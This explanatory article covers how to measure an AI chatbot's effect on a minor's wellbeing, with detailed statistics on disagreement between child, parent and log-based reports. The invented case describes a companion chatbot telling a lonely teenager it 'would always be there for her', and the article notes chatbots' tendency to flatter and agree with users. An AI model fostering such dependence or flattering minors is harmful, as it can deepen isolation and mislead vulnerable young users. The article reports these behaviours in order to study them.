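# Whose report counts when evaluating an AI system's effect on a minor's wellbeing

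## What is being measured, and who can report it

Children and teenagers use AI chatbots for homework and entertainment, and many also use them for company or for advice about their feelings. Safety evaluations try to establish whether these chatbots help or harm young users. An evaluator can ask the young person, ask a parent or guardian, or examine the conversations and the pattern of use, but these sources often disagree. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz and colleagues, 2022) traces psychological research on such disagreements back to the 1950s and notes that the field still has no agreed rules for combining different people's reports about the same child.

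In an invented case, Nora, who is 14, has talked most nights for two months to a companion chatbot, an AI system that people use for ongoing social, emotional or romantic conversation. She says it helps because it calms her down and nothing she types gets repeated at school. Her father has watched her stop coming downstairs after dinner and give up football, and he thinks she is withdrawing. The log contains long conversations between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., mostly about a falling-out with two friends. The chatbot's replies are kind, and twice it suggested that she talk to a parent. Once, when she wrote that she preferred it to anyone in her class, it replied that it would always be there for her.

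All three accounts can be true. Nora may well feel calmer, her father may be right that she has pulled away, and the log is accurate about what it records.

### System behaviour, use and effect

An evaluation of Nora's chatbot could measure how the system behaves, how she uses it, or how that use affects her. Evaluators can easily switch from one to another without noticing.

System behaviour is what the software writes in reply to a given message. Researchers can measure it without a child present by running simulated-user tests, in which a model plays the young user. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 such conversations with 18 chatbots. They found a failure rate of 43.3% across their safety criteria, or 24.9% when a prompt told the chatbot that its user was a teenager and that safety came first.

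Use covers how often the child talks to the system, at what time of day, for what purpose and who knows about it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 63% of those had told nobody about it.

Effect means a change in the child, compared with how she would have been without the chatbot. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe what Nora would be like if she had never installed the app. It is also presumably what parents and regulators most want to know.

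*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides safety evaluation along similar lines, into capability, human interaction and systemic impact, because a system's capability alone does not determine whether anyone is at risk. For a single child, use and effect both fall within the human-interaction layer, where it is useful to distinguish them.

Good data on a chatbot's behaviour and use can help an evaluator estimate minors' possible exposure to poor replies, but does not by itself establish the effect on them. An unusually explicit example in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which chatbots gave poor replies in adolescent mental-health scenarios by estimates of how many American teenagers have such conversations. One result is that about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month involving self-injury receive replies with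 too little empathy or understanding. That estimate rests on an assumed frequency of use, and the paper presents its figures as illustrations of possible exposure. They do not estimate the probability of harm, the number of young people harmed or any clinical outcome. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) similarly states that benchmark scores do not establish that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised.

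Usage data alone are no better a guide, because two hours a night of collaborative story-writing look the same as two hours of going over the same quarrel. A Korean study, *Associations of smartphone use duration and loneliness with depressive symptoms*, is consistent with wider evidence that total screen time has only a limited independent association with adolescent mental health. Motives for use, and whether it interferes with daily life, may explain more.

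Nora's answer that "it helps" is good evidence about her experience of the conversations, but much weaker evidence that she is better off for having had them. In McBain's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, and their survey did not assess the quality of the advice.

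### What counts as wellbeing

The broadest definition in current use is the United Nations framework's, which describes adolescent wellbeing as a state in which adolescents "thrive and are able to achieve their full potential". *Developing global measurement guidance to strengthen adolescent well-being data generation and use* (Keogh, Newby and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework's five domains: health and nutrition; connectedness and contribution to society; safety and a supportive environment; learning and employability; and agency and resilience. The framework covers both adolescents' views of their own lives and their material conditions. Keogh and her colleagues complain that existing indicators focus heavily on problems such as anxiety, bullying and substance use, and seldom include adolescents' own perspectives.

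Studies of young people and AI measure only parts of wellbeing, chosen from mood, symptoms of anxiety or depression, loneliness, relationships with family and friends, sleep, and daily functioning (whether the child gets to school, keeps up with work and sees people). Symptoms and functioning need separate measures because two teenagers with equally low mood can differ a lot in how well they get through a week. *Standardization of health outcomes assessment for depression and anxiety*, by an international working group on outcomes, lists them as distinct domains. A study that includes only a depression scale cannot detect that a chatbot made a teenager more confident in class, or less willing to make her own decisions.

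Much of this research divides children's difficulties into internalising problems, which the child feels mainly inwardly, such as anxiety and low mood, and externalising problems, which show in behaviour such as aggression and rule-breaking. The Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, a 25-item form with versions for children, parents and teachers, combines emotional and peer problems into an internalising score, and conduct problems and hyperactivity into an externalising score. Nazeer, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *The extent to which child- and parent-report Revised Children’s Anxiety and Depression*, gave it to 231 English children aged 11 to 16. 29.9% scored above the cut-off for internalising problems and 15.2% for externalising ones, based on their own answers. The sample had poorer mental health than the country as a whole, so these are not national rates. Nora's distress over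 her friends and her withdrawal would both count as internalising, although people at home can see the withdrawal.

### The three sources

An informant is anyone who reports on a child's state or behaviour, including the child. Self-report means the child's own answers about their feelings, relationships or use of an AI system. Guardian report means answers about the child from a parent or other responsible adult. The third source is the behavioural measure, a record or coded observation of what the child or the AI system did, such as a conversation log, time spent in an app, or a rated video of a child talking to a stranger.

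Researchers choose informants based on what each can observe. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* compares this to how a journalist chooses sources, since a teacher knows the classroom, a parent knows the home, and nobody would pick between them at random. An informant discrepancy is a difference between two informants' reports about the same child and the same matter. For example, Nora might rate her mood as fine while her father rates it as low. If Nora says the chatbot helps and her father says she has given up football, they are describing different things, so this isn't strictly an informant discrepancy.

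Studies often take different outcomes from different people. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two versions of a chatbot's conversation with a student to 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. The chatbot spoke like a caring friend in the "relational" version, while in the "transparent" version it was supportive but reminded the student that AI has no feelings. The adolescents reported their own stress, anxiety and social isolation, and the parents reported the adolescents' depressive symptoms, family relationships and friendships. In *Adolescent loneliness in the United States*, caregivers reported psychological problems in late childhood, and the adolescents reported their own loneliness at around 14. The caregivers' reports predicted loneliness, mainly where depressive problems had persisted.

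Behavioural measures are in one sense more objective than either kind of report, because a person's motives don't affect a timestamp. But somebody still has to decide what the record means. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label which conversations were about loneliness, and they describe those labels as exploratory and unvalidated.

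### Five numbers

Almost every finding about these sources comes as one of a handful of statistics.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose three teenagers rate their own low mood at 10, 14 and 18, and their parents rate it at 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, even though each parent's score is six points below their child's. This is because correlation measures whether informants put children in a similar order with similar spacing, and a constant gap in level doesn't affect it. Charamut and colleagues cite an average correlation of about .28 between real informants reporting on the same young person's mental health.

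Cohen's kappa is for yes-or-no judgements, and it corrects for agreement by luck. The children in Nazeer's study provide a real example. On one anxiety and depression questionnaire, 62 of the 231 scored above the cut-off; on the emotional scale of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, 60 did. Forty-seven children were above it on both, and 156 on neither. The two forms therefore agreed about 203 children, or 88%, which sounds excellent. But most children fall below any cut-off, and two unrelated tests with those same rates would agree about 61% of the time by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the tests actually fill:

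(0.879 − 0.611) ÷ (1 − 0.611) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 0.69 is respectable, since 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Even so, 28 children would be picked out by only one of the two forms, although each child filled in both. Scores on the study's main questionnaires correlated at .77 to .84, but measures that correlate strongly may not identify the same children.

Kappa also becomes unstable when a category is rare. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) sorted Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions into categories, and did not report kappa for any category that appeared in fewer than five of its 100 test posts.

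Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test matches a criterion, a separate measure that researchers use to check it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the problem whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Sehgal's team linked the ChatGPT histories of 766 people, recruited online and not a youth sample, to a depression questionnaire on which 195 of them reached the threshold for at least moderate symptoms. The team then tried to identify those 195 from language alone. Sensitivity was 48.7%, and only 34.1% of the people flagged were above the threshold. Across the full sample, that would mean about 95 people caught, 100 missed and 184 wrongly flagged, for a specificity of roughly 68%. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this is too weak for screening. The criterion was itself a self-report, so these figures measure how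 well the method predicted what people would say about themselves.

A standardised effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread between people. In the same study, participants above the depression threshold had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7% for the others. The gap is 4.5 percentage points and the typical spread is about 12.5, so *d* is 0.36, which is between small and medium by the usual convention. The groups overlap heavily, and many people with few symptoms chat late at night.

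The data support few conclusions about Nora's one-in-the-morning conversations. They could not show why people were awake, since insomnia, rumination, loneliness and shift work would all fit. And *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cautions that findings from adults do not automatically carry over to adolescents.

### Choosing a source, choosing the harms

A child's wellbeing has no fixed reference point against which reports can be checked. *Parent-adolescent informant discrepancy on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*, which draws on a large British cohort study, states that parent and adolescent reports are both prone to error and that neither can serve as the gold standard. Logs do not fill the gap, because they record what people typed and when, which is not a measure of wellbeing.

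So an evaluator who picks one source also decides, perhaps without meaning to, which harms the evaluation can find. If only Nora answers, the evaluator finds a benefit. If only her father answers, the evaluator finds social withdrawal but misses the chatbot's remark about always being there. An evaluator who reads only the log sees that remark but doesn't learn about the football.

In the Reddit study, Berkane's team compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums with 139 from parenting forums and found different patterns of risks and benefits. Sexual or age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers'. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 5% of the parents' posts and 27% of the teenagers'. On attachment and dependence the two groups were close, at 16% and 19%. Berkane and colleagues argue that parents report what they can see from outside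 the conversation. Parents can notice hours of late-night use or explicit messages in a log, but a chat in which a teenager vents about a friend looks like any other. This explanation is plausible, but the data can't prove it, because the parents and teenagers came from different families, some of the parents were writing about much younger children, and people tend to post on parenting forums after something has gone wrong.

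Even a careful study with two informants can have the same problem. Kim's team found that adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one (51.3 against 44.9, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation in the reference population). They found no reliable difference in depressive symptoms. But the anxiety scores came from the adolescents and the depression scores from their parents, so the contrast could equally reflect a difference between the symptoms or a difference between the informants. The parents were not simply unobservant, since their ratings of family relationships did differ between the groups. Separating the two explanations would require depression scores from the adolescents themselves.

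## How far parents and children disagree about symptoms and relationships

Whether a change of informant alone could produce a result like Kim's depends on how much parents and children normally differ. Psychologists began measuring this long before chatbots, mostly with symptom questionnaires, and they keep finding that the two reports are related, but not closely. None of the studies below asked about an AI system, so their figures give an evaluator a baseline for parents and teenagers in general but don't show whether heavy chatbot use makes agreement better or worse.

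### The pooled correlations

A 1987 meta-analysis by Thomas Achenbach and colleagues, which combined the results of 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986, found that parents' and children's reports of the child's emotional and behavioural problems correlated at .25 on average. De Los Reyes (2013) summarises the other main findings in *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research*. Two people who see a child in the same setting agree more than two who see the child in different settings, such as a parent and a teacher. Informants also agree more about younger children than older ones, and more about externalising problems than internalising ones.

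De Los Reyes and different colleagues repeated the exercise in 2015 with 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. Pedersen, Jozefiak and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children with internalizing*. The average correlation was .28 overall (the same figure that Charamut and colleagues cite), .25 for internalising problems and .30 for externalising ones. Those averages mix several pairings of parents, teachers and children. For parents and children alone, the correlations were .26 for internalising and .32 for externalising problems. Squaring these shows that a straight-line prediction from one report accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other for internalising problems and about 10% for externalising problems.

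Some large studies find closer agreement. *Cross-Informant Agreement on the Child Behavior Checklist for Youths*, a meta-analysis of 169 studies that used the same popular family of questionnaires, reports parent-youth correlations between .33 and .40, depending on the scale. Teacher-youth correlations were lower, between .19 and .32. Leslie Rescorla and colleagues analysed the same questionnaires for 27,861 young people in 25 societies and found an average parent-youth correlation of .45 for total problems. Closely matched parent and child forms probably help, since the broader meta-analyses pool studies that used many different instruments.

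Rescorla's team also checked whether parents and teenagers have different ideas about which problems teenagers have. ASEBA's *Parent-Youth and Parent-Teacher Agreement on Children’s Mental Health Problems in Many Societies*, a summary by the questionnaires' publisher, reports that the researchers averaged each item's rating over all the parents in a society, did the same for all the young people, and found that the two sets of averages correlated at .85. Within individual families, the average correlation between the parent's and the teenager's item ratings was only .33. So parents and teenagers broadly agree about which problems are common at that age, but agree much less about which of them a particular teenager has.

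Agreement between caregivers and adolescents also varies widely from study to study. Giannakopoulos and Prassou (2026), in *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence*, reviewed 30 reports on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and could pool seven studies comparing the two groups. The average correlation was .33 for inattention and .32 for hyperactivity and impulsivity. But the prediction interval, the range within which the correlation in a similar new study would probably fall, ran from −.07 to .64 for inattention and from −.28 to .74 for hyperactivity. A new study could therefore find almost no relationship between the two reports, or quite a strong one, and still be consistent with the review.

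The ADHD figures also complicate the rule that people agree more about what they can see. Parents can see fidgeting more easily than lapses in concentration, yet the two correlations are almost the same. Both may be slightly too high, since they fell to .24 and .27 when Giannakopoulos and Prassou left out the studies with the most serious methodological problems.

### What a correlation of .28 does to a list of names

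Evaluators often want to know which children are doing badly, and for this purpose a correlation of .28 is worse than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 children and their parents each complete a questionnaire about the child, and the two sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of .28. The evaluator flags the 100 children with the highest self-reported scores and the 100 with the highest parent-reported scores.

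If the reports were unrelated, about 10 children would appear on both lists by chance. With a correlation of .28, about 21 do, leaving 79 on each list who are missing from the other. In total, 179 children are on at least one list, and an evaluator who asked only the parents or only the children would find 100 of them.

The two reports still agree for 84% of the children, because 821 are on neither list. But chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only about .12.

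Even at a correlation of .55, which is high for this field, only about 36 of every 100 flagged children would appear on both lists.

The example is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because it assumes tidy distributions that real symptom scores rarely have. Most children score near the bottom and a few score very high. But Rescorla's team found the same imbalance in real data, with informants disagreeing far more often about which young people had clinically elevated scores than about which were in the normal range. Some of this imbalance is arithmetic, as in the example, where parents agree with 91% of the children who did not flag themselves but only 21% of those who did.

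### Order and level

Whether parents' scores are generally lower than children's matters a great deal when a single fixed cut-off is used. It didn't affect the example because each informant had a separate top 10%.

In the extreme case, parents' and children's scores put the 1,000 children in exactly the same order, a correlation of 1, but every parent's score is half a standard deviation lower than the child's. A cut-off that flags 100 children on their own answers would then flag only about 37 of them on their parents' answers.

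This second problem is fairly easy to fix, because an evaluator who knows the size of the gap can set a different cut-off for each informant. Changing the cut-offs can't fix a low correlation, though. If Nora's father rates every teenager's mood a few points too high, the evaluator can subtract those points. But that correction wouldn't resolve the disagreement if he ranked Nora among the happiest in her class and she ranked herself among the saddest.

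In the 169-study meta-analysis, parents' and youths' reports differed little in average level, and the size of the difference depended on the young person, the parent, the setting of the assessment and the scale. Agreement about order varied less across studies. An evaluator therefore can't safely use another study to correct for level unless its sample is similar to the one under evaluation.

### Who reports more

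In the general population, young people usually report more problems in themselves than their parents report in them. This was true of total problem scores in all 25 societies that Rescorla's team studied.

The most detailed recent study, *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales* (Keller, Langmeyer and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers to the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire from 5,224 parent-child pairs in a nationally representative German health survey conducted between 2014 and 2017. The children were aged 11 to 17, and the mother answered in three-quarters of the pairs. Children rated their total difficulties at 9.6 out of 40 on average, while their parents rated them at 7.1. That gap is about half a standard deviation, the same size as in the invented case above. The correlation was .55, so the two sets of scores ranked the children unusually similarly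 even though the children's own scores were noticeably higher.

The gap between parents' and children's ratings was largest for emotional problems, hyperactivity and problems with peers, and close to zero for conduct problems and kindness to others. It varied even more between individual questions. Children rated themselves much higher than their parents did on having many worries (0.80 against 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 2), and their answers correlated at only .27. For being bullied, the average ratings were nearly equal and the correlation was .44.

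The question about fighting shows how the choice of statistic can mislead. Keller's team used a version of kappa that adjusts for rare answers, and it showed good agreement between parents and children about fighting, at .78. The correlation was .10. Hardly anyone reported any fighting, so the high kappa mostly reflects thousands of pairs agreeing that nothing had happened. Nora's evaluator could have the same problem with any rare harm, such as a chatbot encouraging self-injury. Parent and child would agree in nearly every family, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from that figure about the families where the harm occurred.

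Keller and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts pairs into groups with similar patterns of scores. They settled on six profiles.

| Profile | Share of pairs | How the two reports compare |
|---|---|---|
| Few internalising problems, moderate hyperactivity | 25.6% | Child reports more |
| Few internalising problems, high hyperactivity and conduct problems | 19.3% | Close agreement |
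| Few problems of any kind | 18.9% | Slight disagreement |
| Many internalising problems, raised externalising problems | 15.3% | Child reports more |
| Slightly raised problems across the board | 15.1% | Moderate disagreement |
| Many problems of every kind | 5.9% | Close agreement, parent slightly higher |

In the 5.9% of pairs where the child had serious difficulties of every kind, the usual gap disappeared and parents reported slightly more than children. The fourth row is more worrying for anyone who relies on parents' reports, because about one pair in seven had a child with considerable emotional difficulties that the parent understated.

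There is some reason to doubt that six is the right number of profiles. The usual statistical criteria kept improving up to eleven profiles without identifying a best number, and the researchers chose six partly because an earlier study had found six. None of the six profiles consists of parents who clearly report more than their children. But when Keller's team sorted the pairs by their answers to the five emotional questions alone, the child reported distress that the parent did not in 15.8% of pairs, and the parent reported concerns that the child did not in 14.7%. Although children's scores were about one point higher on average, a sizeable minority of families differed in the opposite direction.

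A family that disagrees about one thing may still agree about others. Only four of the 5,224 pairs fell into the "child reports more" group on all four problem scales, no more than chance would produce. A looser method found that parents consistently reported more across several scales in 9.9% of pairs, and children did in 5.3%. Under either method, a parent who has missed a child's anxiety may still be well informed about the child's friendships or conduct.

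### Children already in treatment

Much less is known about children whose families have brought them to a clinic, who are also the children an evaluator might worry about most. The German profiles suggest that the usual gap narrows or reverses when problems are severe, but they come from a population survey, and the reversal was small. Individual studies in the ADHD review disagree. In one, mothers reported more symptoms than their adolescents (9.4 against 8.3 on average), while in a twin sample the adolescents reported more hyperactivity than their parents did. These studies don't establish that parents' scores are generally higher relative to their children's in clinics than elsewhere, though that would be reasonable to expect, since a parent has usually decided that the child needs help.

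Evidence on how closely the reports agree in clinics is also mixed. Keller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire by Bergström and Baviskar. In the general population, correlations between the reports were .30 to .38 for the separate scales and .46 for total difficulties. In clinical samples, the correlations were higher for the separate scales, at .40 to .53, but lower for total difficulties, at .38.

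Agreement on diagnoses is even less stable. Across the ADHD studies, kappa between caregivers and adolescents ranged from about zero in a sample of children referred to inner-city clinics to .51 in a community survey. The studies also used different rules for diagnosis, which can affect agreement. In one study, kappa was .16 when the two informants only had to agree on symptoms, and .08 when the symptoms also had to impair the child's life. Any evaluation that counts "cases" of harm to young users will face the same difficulty, and needs to state what counts as a case before anyone compares the informants.

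### Suicidal thoughts

Disagreement is most serious when a missed answer could be dangerous, as with suicidal thoughts. Jones, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts*, interviewed 5,137 young people aged 11 to 17 from a large paediatric health network in the Philadelphia area, and one adult for each, nearly always a parent or step-parent. The researchers asked both whether the adolescent had ever thought about killing themselves and whether the adolescent had often thought about death or dying.

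Parents and adolescents agreed moderately about whether the adolescent had thoughts of killing themselves (kappa = .466), but agreement about recurrent thoughts of death was low (kappa = .171). Half of the parents whose children reported thoughts of killing themselves did not know about them, and when parents reported such thoughts in their child, 48% of the adolescents said they had never had them. For recurrent thoughts of death, 75.6% of parents did not know about the thoughts their children reported, and 67.5% of adolescents said they had never had the thoughts their parents reported.

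Together, these percentages imply that for every 100 adolescents who reported thoughts of killing themselves, about 50 had a parent who also reported them, and parents reported them for roughly 46 others who said no. Parent and child therefore both reported these thoughts in only about a third of the cases where either did. Asking only the adolescents, or only the parents, would have found around two-thirds of these cases. For thoughts of death, parent and child both reported them in about one in six cases.

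Jones and colleagues describe parents as "unaware" and say that adolescents "denied" their thoughts, which assumes that whoever reported the thoughts was right. This assumption is sensible for a clinician, who would rather follow up a false alarm than miss a real one, but it is less secure for measurement. An adolescent who answers no may be hiding something or may have forgotten, but a parent can also misread a remark made in anger. The interviews can't distinguish these cases because there was no independent record of what the adolescent had thought.

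Agreement was worse for younger adolescents, according to CHOP's *Parents and Teens Don’t See Eye to Eye on Suicide Risk* (2019), a summary from the children's hospital where the researchers worked. In Achenbach's meta-analysis, by contrast, informants generally agreed more about younger children. Fathers were more often unaware than mothers, and both unawareness and denial were more common in racial minority families. A safety evaluation that relied on parents to report suicidal thoughts would therefore miss about half of the adolescents who would have disclosed them if asked, and more in some groups than in others.

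### Reports about the relationship itself

Parents and children might be expected to agree better about how they get on, since both of them are there. They don't.

*Congruence of Parents' and Children's Perceptions of Parenting* (Korelitz and Garber, 2016) combined 476 effect sizes from 85 studies that all used the same questionnaire about how a parent behaves. The questionnaire covers acceptance (warmth and support), behavioural control (rules and supervision) and psychological control (pressure through guilt or the withdrawal of affection).

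| Parenting behaviour | Mother and child | Father and child |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | .28 | .29 |
| Psychological control | .27 | .25 |
| Behavioural control | .23 | .23 |

These correlations are about as low as those for symptoms. They are lowest for behavioural control, which is odd if parents and children agree more about things they can both observe, because a curfew is easier to observe than a feeling of being loved. But the differences between the rows are too small to support strong conclusions.

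Korelitz and Garber found that parents described their own behaviour more favourably overall than their children did, but the size and direction of the gap depended on the type of behaviour and on whether the parent was the mother or the father. Agreement also varied with the child's age, race and clinical status, and with whether the family was intact. Earlier studies had been inconsistent about how much parents and adolescents disagree and what predicts it, so Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Discordance in parents' and adolescents' reports of parenting*, used a much larger pool of 313 studies to estimate both.

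Parents on average describe the relationship more favorably than their children do, but the method of asking can reverse this. *Perceptions of Parenting in Daily Life* collected daily reports, and the researchers expected parents to be more positive. Instead, adolescents reported more warmth and less criticism from their mothers and fathers than the parents reported about themselves. A parent who describes the relationship generously overall may still remember snapping at breakfast when asked about that day. Families also varied widely. In some, parent and adolescent gave similar reports, and in others the adolescent was more negative.

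This matters for research on companion chatbots because one of the main worries is that they displace or damage relationships at home. In Kim's study, only parents rated family relationships. With correlations this low, the adolescents' own answers might have shown a larger difference between the two groups, a smaller one, or none.

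## Why the reports differ, and how to tell information from error

None of these correlations shows who is wrong, or whether anyone is. Nora's father might rate her mood lower than she does because she is gloomier at home than at school, because he can't see what she feels, because he is low himself, or because his question was worded differently from hers. An evaluator should keep both reports if she is gloomier at home, but fix the form if the wording is at fault.

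The best-known account of why reports differ is the Attribution Bias Context Model, which Andres De Los Reyes and Alan Kazdin published in 2005. *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) summarises three ways informants differ. The first is whether they attribute a child's behaviour to the child's character or to circumstances. The second is how serious they think a behaviour must be before it needs treatment. The third is context, which covers both where they see the child and where researchers question them, such as a clinic or a community survey. *Parent-adolescent informant discrepancy on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*, the British cohort study, describes the second more broadly, to include informants' own cognitive biases, such as the effects of a parent's depression. Reports can also differ because children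 hide things or questionnaires work badly.

### Different settings, hidden feelings and secrets

Children behave differently with different people, so two accurate informants can disagree. Informants with the same role agree much better. In the two large meta-analyses cited in *Is Parent–Child Disagreement on Child Anxiety Explained by Differences in Measurement Properties?* (Olino, Finsaas and colleagues, 2018), two parents' ratings of the same child correlated at about .6, against .29 for informants with different relationships to the child. That fits the idea that setting matters, but two parents also talk to each other about the child and may share the same mistakes. Better evidence comes from a study of aggression that De Los Reyes and colleagues describe, in which parents and teachers agreed more when the situations that provoked the child at home and at school were more alike.

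A second cause is that other people can't observe a child's feelings directly. The British study compared questionnaire answers from 6,947 pairs of parents and 17-year-olds, collected in 2018 and 2019. Parents reported fewer emotional symptoms than their children, by 0.62 standard deviations for daughters and 0.23 for sons. Girls reported more of these symptoms than boys, so their parents had more to miss.

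In the study's adjusted estimates, parents' and teenagers' reports differed most on conduct problems, with a gap of 0.90 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for emotional symptoms and 0.20 for problems with peers. In the raw scores, the gap was larger for emotional symptoms than for conduct problems. Visibility alone doesn't explain the adjusted result, since fighting and stealing are visible in principle. But a 17-year-old does many things away from home and has good reason not to mention some of them. Parents may also know about bad behaviour and prefer not to report it. The study can't distinguish a teenager who conceals from a parent who understates, because both lower the parent's score.

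Young people may conceal their chatbot use too, since most of the young advice-seekers in McBain's survey had told nobody. But secrecy can also distort a self-report if the teenager suspects that a parent will read the answers.

### What counts as a problem

Informants can watch the same behaviour and still report it differently. Nora's father counts Nora's giving up football as withdrawal, while she may think of it as getting her evenings back. Teachers and parents also have different ideas of what is normal, because a teacher has seen hundreds of children of the same age and a parent perhaps two or three.

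In the first of two experiments that De Los Reyes and colleagues describe, clinicians read descriptions of children and rated how likely each child was to have conduct disorder. They were more likely to see a child's behaviour as a sign of the disorder when the child's circumstances included a known risk factor, such as a parent with mental illness. So a judgement about behaviour depends partly on the explanation available to the person making it. These circumstances do make the disorder more likely, so the effect isn't necessarily a bias.

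The second experiment concerned how much mothers knew about their adolescents' whereabouts and activities. Researchers trained mothers and adolescents to think about particular settings, such as parties or trips to the mall, before answering. The training moved their reports further apart, with mothers claiming more knowledge than their adolescents credited them with. If careless answering were the main reason for the disagreement, the training should have brought the reports closer together. The researchers attribute the wider gap to mothers and adolescents drawing on different settings. The training could also have made the mothers overconfident, and a record of where the adolescents had actually been would help to decide between the two explanations.

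The gap in the British study was also larger for better-educated parents, who understated emotional symptoms by 0.56 standard deviations relative to their children's own reports, compared with 0.40 for other parents. The researchers suggest that educated parents may have a rosier view of their children, but they call the effect small and want it replicated.

### A parent's own distress

According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, depressed parents notice and remember more of their child's bad behaviour, and so overreport it. If this is right, a depressed parent's reports of bad behaviour are unreliable.

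The British study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. About a third of the parents had at least moderate psychological distress, and their reports were closer to their children's. For emotional symptoms, the gap between parent and child reports was 0.19 standard deviations in these families and 0.55 in the others. For peer problems, the gap almost disappeared when the parent was distressed. The researchers infer that distressed parents may be more alert to their children's difficulties, and so report them more accurately.

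Distressed parents' closer agreement with their children doesn't prove that these parents are more accurate. Parents in this sample generally reported fewer problems than their children did, so anything that raised a parent's ratings would narrow the gap, whether it was insight or a gloomy outlook. The researchers point out that distressed parents also agreed better about their children's kindness and helpfulness, but a gloomy outlook would narrow that gap too, because parents usually rate these traits higher than teenagers do. However, the adolescents with distressed parents did report more difficulties themselves, which suggests that at least part of what these parents saw was real.

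By contrast, the Taiwanese study *Relationship between parenting stress and informant discrepancies on symptoms of ADHD/ODD* found that, among 299 preschoolers, parents' distress was associated with their own ratings of the child but not with the teachers' ratings. Distress also predicted the parent-teacher gap for every type of symptom. This pattern could arise because distress distorts parents' ratings, or because distressed parents have children who behave worse at home and normally at school.

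*The Operations Triad Model and Youth Mental Health Assessments* calls the evidence for depression-distortion weak. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* gives one reason. A parent's depression can affect both the child and the parent's view of the child, and studies of bias have not separated the two effects. An evaluator who discounts Nora's father's report because he is depressed could therefore be discarding a report from a household that really is struggling.

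### Unreliable questionnaires

Some disagreement is just noise. A person who fills in the same form twice, a few weeks apart, will not give identical answers, and this limits how well any two reports can correlate. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one report × reliability of the other)

where reliability runs from 0 to 1. On the anxiety questionnaire that Olino and colleagues used, scores from repeated testing agreed at .70 to .80. If both reports had a reliability of .75, two informants with exactly the same underlying view would correlate at .75. An observed correlation of .28 would correspond to a true one of about .37. So noise of this size explains some of the disagreement between parents and children, but most of it would remain even with perfect questionnaires.

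Faulty wording is a separate problem because it can push all the answers in one direction. On the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, the parent's form includes the item "nervous or clingy in new situations", while the matching item on the older child's form covers only being nervous. Many 17-year-olds are nervous in new situations without being clingy.

### The Operations Triad Model

De Los Reyes and colleagues proposed the Operations Triad Model, which distinguishes three patterns in a set of reports. In converging operations, the reports support the same conclusion. In diverging operations, they support different conclusions because the child's behaviour really varies and each informant has picked up part of the variation. In compensating operations, they differ because of faults in the measures or the informants, so researchers can reasonably compensate by combining the reports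 statistically or discarding a bad one.

The model is partly a criticism of researchers, who typically justify asking several informants by saying that each has a unique perspective, but then analyse the answers as if everything unique were error. Common variance is the part of the differences between children on which informants agree, and unique variance is the part that only one informant's report captures. *The Operations Triad Model and Youth Mental Health Assessments* argues that over 95% of what such reports contribute to predicting other outcomes is unique variance. If so, a method that keeps only the common variance would discard nearly all of that contribution. But random error is also unique to each informant, so a large unique share doesn't show that the unique part is worth keeping.

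To tell information from error, researchers have to predict whether the reports will agree before they collect data. If they expect agreement, they set a threshold for it, for example that eight of ten outcome measures must show that a treatment worked. If they expect disagreement, they say what it will reflect and include a criterion that could prove them wrong. Before testing whether the disagreement corresponds to that criterion, they also check that each report is reliable and valid on its own and that the informants' forms match.

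Researchers have to make the prediction before they see the results, because a study with enough measures will nearly always contain some pattern that seems to explain the disagreement. The criterion also has to be independent of the person reporting, because a parent who overstates a child's problems on one form will probably do so on the next.

In Nora's case, an evaluator might predict that teenagers whose parents report withdrawal, but who don't report it themselves, are withdrawn with their families and not with their friends. The evaluator could film each teenager talking to a parent and then to a friend, and have people who have seen neither questionnaire rate the videos. If these teenagers were quiet with the parent and lively with the friend, both reports would contain information. If they were equally lively in both conversations, the prediction would have failed.

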